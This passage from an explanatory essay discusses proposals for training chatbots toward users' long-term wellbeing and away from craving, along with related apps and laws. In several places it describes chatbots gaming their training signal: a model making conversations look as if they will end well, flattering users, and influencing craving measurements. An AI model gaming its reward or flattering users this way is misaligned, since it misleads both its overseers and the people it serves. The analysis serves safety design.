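Anderson and colleagues think AI companies should still offer at least one widely available, optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing. Their target is broader than craving and includes less regret, progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs. Companies would ask volunteers follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. At first, the companies would use the answers only to evaluate models, and would train on them only after researchers had validated them.

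They illustrate the problem with a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer may be reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest assessment. Anderson and colleagues propose three grades of training signal to address this, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. **Markers in a single reply.** A judge scores whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty, encourages them to consider the other person's perspective, and offers sympathy without endorsing their account. This can be done at once, but researchers would have to show that the markers predict later wellbeing.
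2. **Forecasts.** A model learns from earlier conversations with known outcomes to predict how an unfinished one will turn out. Training then uses the forecast to reward or penalize replies before the outcome is known.
3. **Comparisons of whole conversations.** Training favours conversations that later led to less regret or greater clarity. Nobody has to decide which reply was responsible, but the company has to collect outcomes over time.

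The second grade deals with credit assignment most directly. Suppose the forecast starts at 60 out of 100 and moves to 62, 55 and 50 after three replies. The replies earn +2, −7 and −5, so the second gets most of the blame. The rewards add up to the overall change of −10, so a reply can't produce a lasting gain by raising the forecast briefly. But the forecaster is another reward model, and a chatbot trained hard against it could learn to make conversations look as if they will end well, much as Meta's twelfth version learned to get high scores from its reward model.

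Users of this mode would also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what it is asked, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges them. As a concierge, the assistant would write the tenant's letter, while as a coach it might mention at 10:20 that the tenant had planned to be asleep by 10:30. It would have to give a brief reason linked to the user's goals or to evidence, and the user could overrule it. The assistant would also watch for patterns such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, and respond at first by slowing the conversation or pointing them out.

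Anderson and colleagues answer four objections. One is that ordinary preference training makes the best default because people dislike being lectured, and they agree to leave the default alone. Another is that long-term outcomes are too hard to measure and too private to collect. They reply that collection should be voluntary and minimal, and that today's engagement measures already affect people's long-term outcomes without anyone auditing them. The last point is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't show that the alternative would work.

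Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode and can leave it, though they concede that labels and defaults can still steer people. The last objection is that companies could solve the problem with product features such as timers, but they expect those features to keep conflicting with a model trained to win approval.

Making the mode voluntary answers several of these objections, but the training data would then come only from people who opt in. The people who choose a coach and fill in follow-up surveys may resemble those who completed 50 Qwantify alerts. A model trained on their answers would fit reflective, well-educated users best, and the people with the strongest cravings might never turn the mode on.

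In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose a wider programme for AI systems to support human flourishing as users define it for themselves. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. They suggest training on very long interactions. A system's memory could then give a user's long-term projects priority over impulsive requests.

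Because such data is hard to collect, they also look for quick signs that predict flourishing. One is a change in how autonomous, competent or connected a person feels. Another is a shift from impulsive desires to reflective ones. A third is whether the assistant taught someone to do a task alone while helping them finish it. Flattery could easily make someone feel competent. The third sign is harder to fake, because a researcher can ask the tenant to write the next letter unaided.

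Laukkonen and colleagues would probably find freedom from craving too narrow a target. They mention Buddhist liberation from craving as one of many ideas of flourishing, and their main criticism of safety work is that it sets a minimum standard without describing anything better. Both papers are proposals, and neither reports a model trained this way.

### Learning value from the timing of return visits

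Some researchers hope to avoid surveys altogether. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta, try to separate value from impulse by looking at when people come back. In their model, every session makes later visits more likely in two ways, one due to impulse and one due to value. Each effect fades over time:

*Extra visits per day after t days = α × β × e^(−βt)*

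Here α is the average number of extra visits a session causes, and β is the rate at which that effect fades. Suppose a clickbait session and a useful session each cause one extra visit on average. If the effect of impulse fades at a rate of 1 per day, 99.9% of the extra visits from clickbait sessions come within a week. If the effect of value fades at 0.1 per day, about half of the extra visits from useful sessions come after the first week.

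Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, visit times alone are enough to tell the two effects apart. In simulations, recommending items by their estimated value served users much better than recommending them for engagement.

Agarwal and colleagues' model depends on the assumption that impulses fade quickly. That is plausible for clickbait, but incentive-sensitization theory holds that strong wanting can last for months or years. The model would wrongly count a lasting compulsion as lasting value. Agarwal and colleagues say that they leave out long-term addictive behaviour, so their method is least reliable for the most serious cravings.

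*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) adds the realistic assumption that interest declines during long use, and describes a recommender that suggests breaks. Its stated aim is long-term engagement. By that measure, a break would be a success if the tenant came back keener the next evening, even if the tenant had spent the day wishing to be back.

### Software meant to reduce craving

Some health apps already aim to reduce craving. *A Smartphone-Delivered Ecological Momentary Intervention for Problem Gambling* reports a trial of an app for people with gambling urges. Among the 22 participants who completed the evaluation, craving was 5.4% lower just after they used the app than just before. Using several of its exercises brought no further benefit. The trial had no control group, and urges often pass unaided, so some or all of the fall might have happened without the app.

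A larger controlled trial, *Craving to Quit* (Garrison et al., 2020), was less encouraging. It randomly assigned smokers to a mindfulness app or to an app that only asked them about their smoking and cravings. After six months, about one in ten had quit in each group, and craving had fallen in both. A developer who tested only the mindfulness app might have credited it with the whole improvement.

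Other apps, such as one sec, try to interrupt impulsive use. When people open a distracting app, one sec makes them wait briefly, then asks whether they still want to continue. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning et al., 2023) found that 280 users backed out of about a third of their attempts. By the sixth week, they were also trying to open those apps about a third less often. These users had chosen to install one sec, and the study counted openings, so it can't show whether they craved the apps less or had just lost a habit.

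### A reward, a limit or an audit

A developer who can measure craving only roughly could still subtract the measurement from the training reward. In the earlier example, policy A helps the tenant with the letter and stops, B goes on to create new desires, and C talks the tenant out of writing. Their preference scores were 6, 15 and 0, and they caused 1, 4 and 0 units of craving.

| Weight on craving | A | B | C | Winner |
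|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 0 | B |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 | A |
| 7 | −1 | −13 | 0 | C |

Only a weight between 3 and 6 selects the policy most people would want. A higher weight pushes the chatbot towards discouraging people, and nobody knows the right weight in advance.

The developer could instead reject any policy that causes more than, say, 2 units of craving, and choose the remaining policy with the highest preference score. This limit rules out B and selects A, which scores 6 to C's 0. Training would not reward the chatbot for reducing craving below the limit, so it would be less likely to learn to lower people's hopes. But a limit of zero would select C again, and a chatbot trained to stay within any limit could learn to influence the measurement.

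In an audit, the company doesn't train on the craving score. It measures craving in an A/B test and holds back the new version if craving has risen. Versions that happen to fool the measurement still get released, so some pressure to game it remains. But the pressure is weaker than it would be in training, because an audit acts once per version. Meta's published loop produced only fifteen versions, while reinforcement learning adjusts a model many times within each one.

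An audit also needs only hundreds of participants instead of tens of thousands. The company could pay them to answer and not ask other users about their feelings. The auditor would have to examine the users with the strongest cravings separately, because an average over all users could hide harm to them. Given how little evidence supports the existing measures, an audit is the safest first step, and a limit makes sense once a measure has predicted later harm. Training directly on craving requires the most reliable measurement and gives the chatbot the strongest incentive to corrupt it.

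### How the law treats compulsive use

Lawmakers have mostly regulated designs that they believe cause compulsive use, without requiring anyone to measure craving. New York's SAFE for Kids Act restricts "addictive feeds" for people under 18 unless a parent consents. The law defines these feeds broadly by their use of personal data to select or rank posts, so a personalized feed can qualify even if its users feel no craving.

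California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours to take a break if the operator knows they are minors. The tenant, an adult who chats for an hour, would not get these reminders. An earlier draft would have required operators to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, the pattern that makes cues more attractive to rats, but legislators removed that provision.

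In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay, breached the Digital Services Act. It criticized the company for disregarding possible indicators of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. Ihssen and Wadsley's survey linked frequent checking to wanting, which supports using the first of these indicators. Companies already hold these records, so they could monitor them without asking users new questions, but the records alone can't distinguish a craving from a habit.
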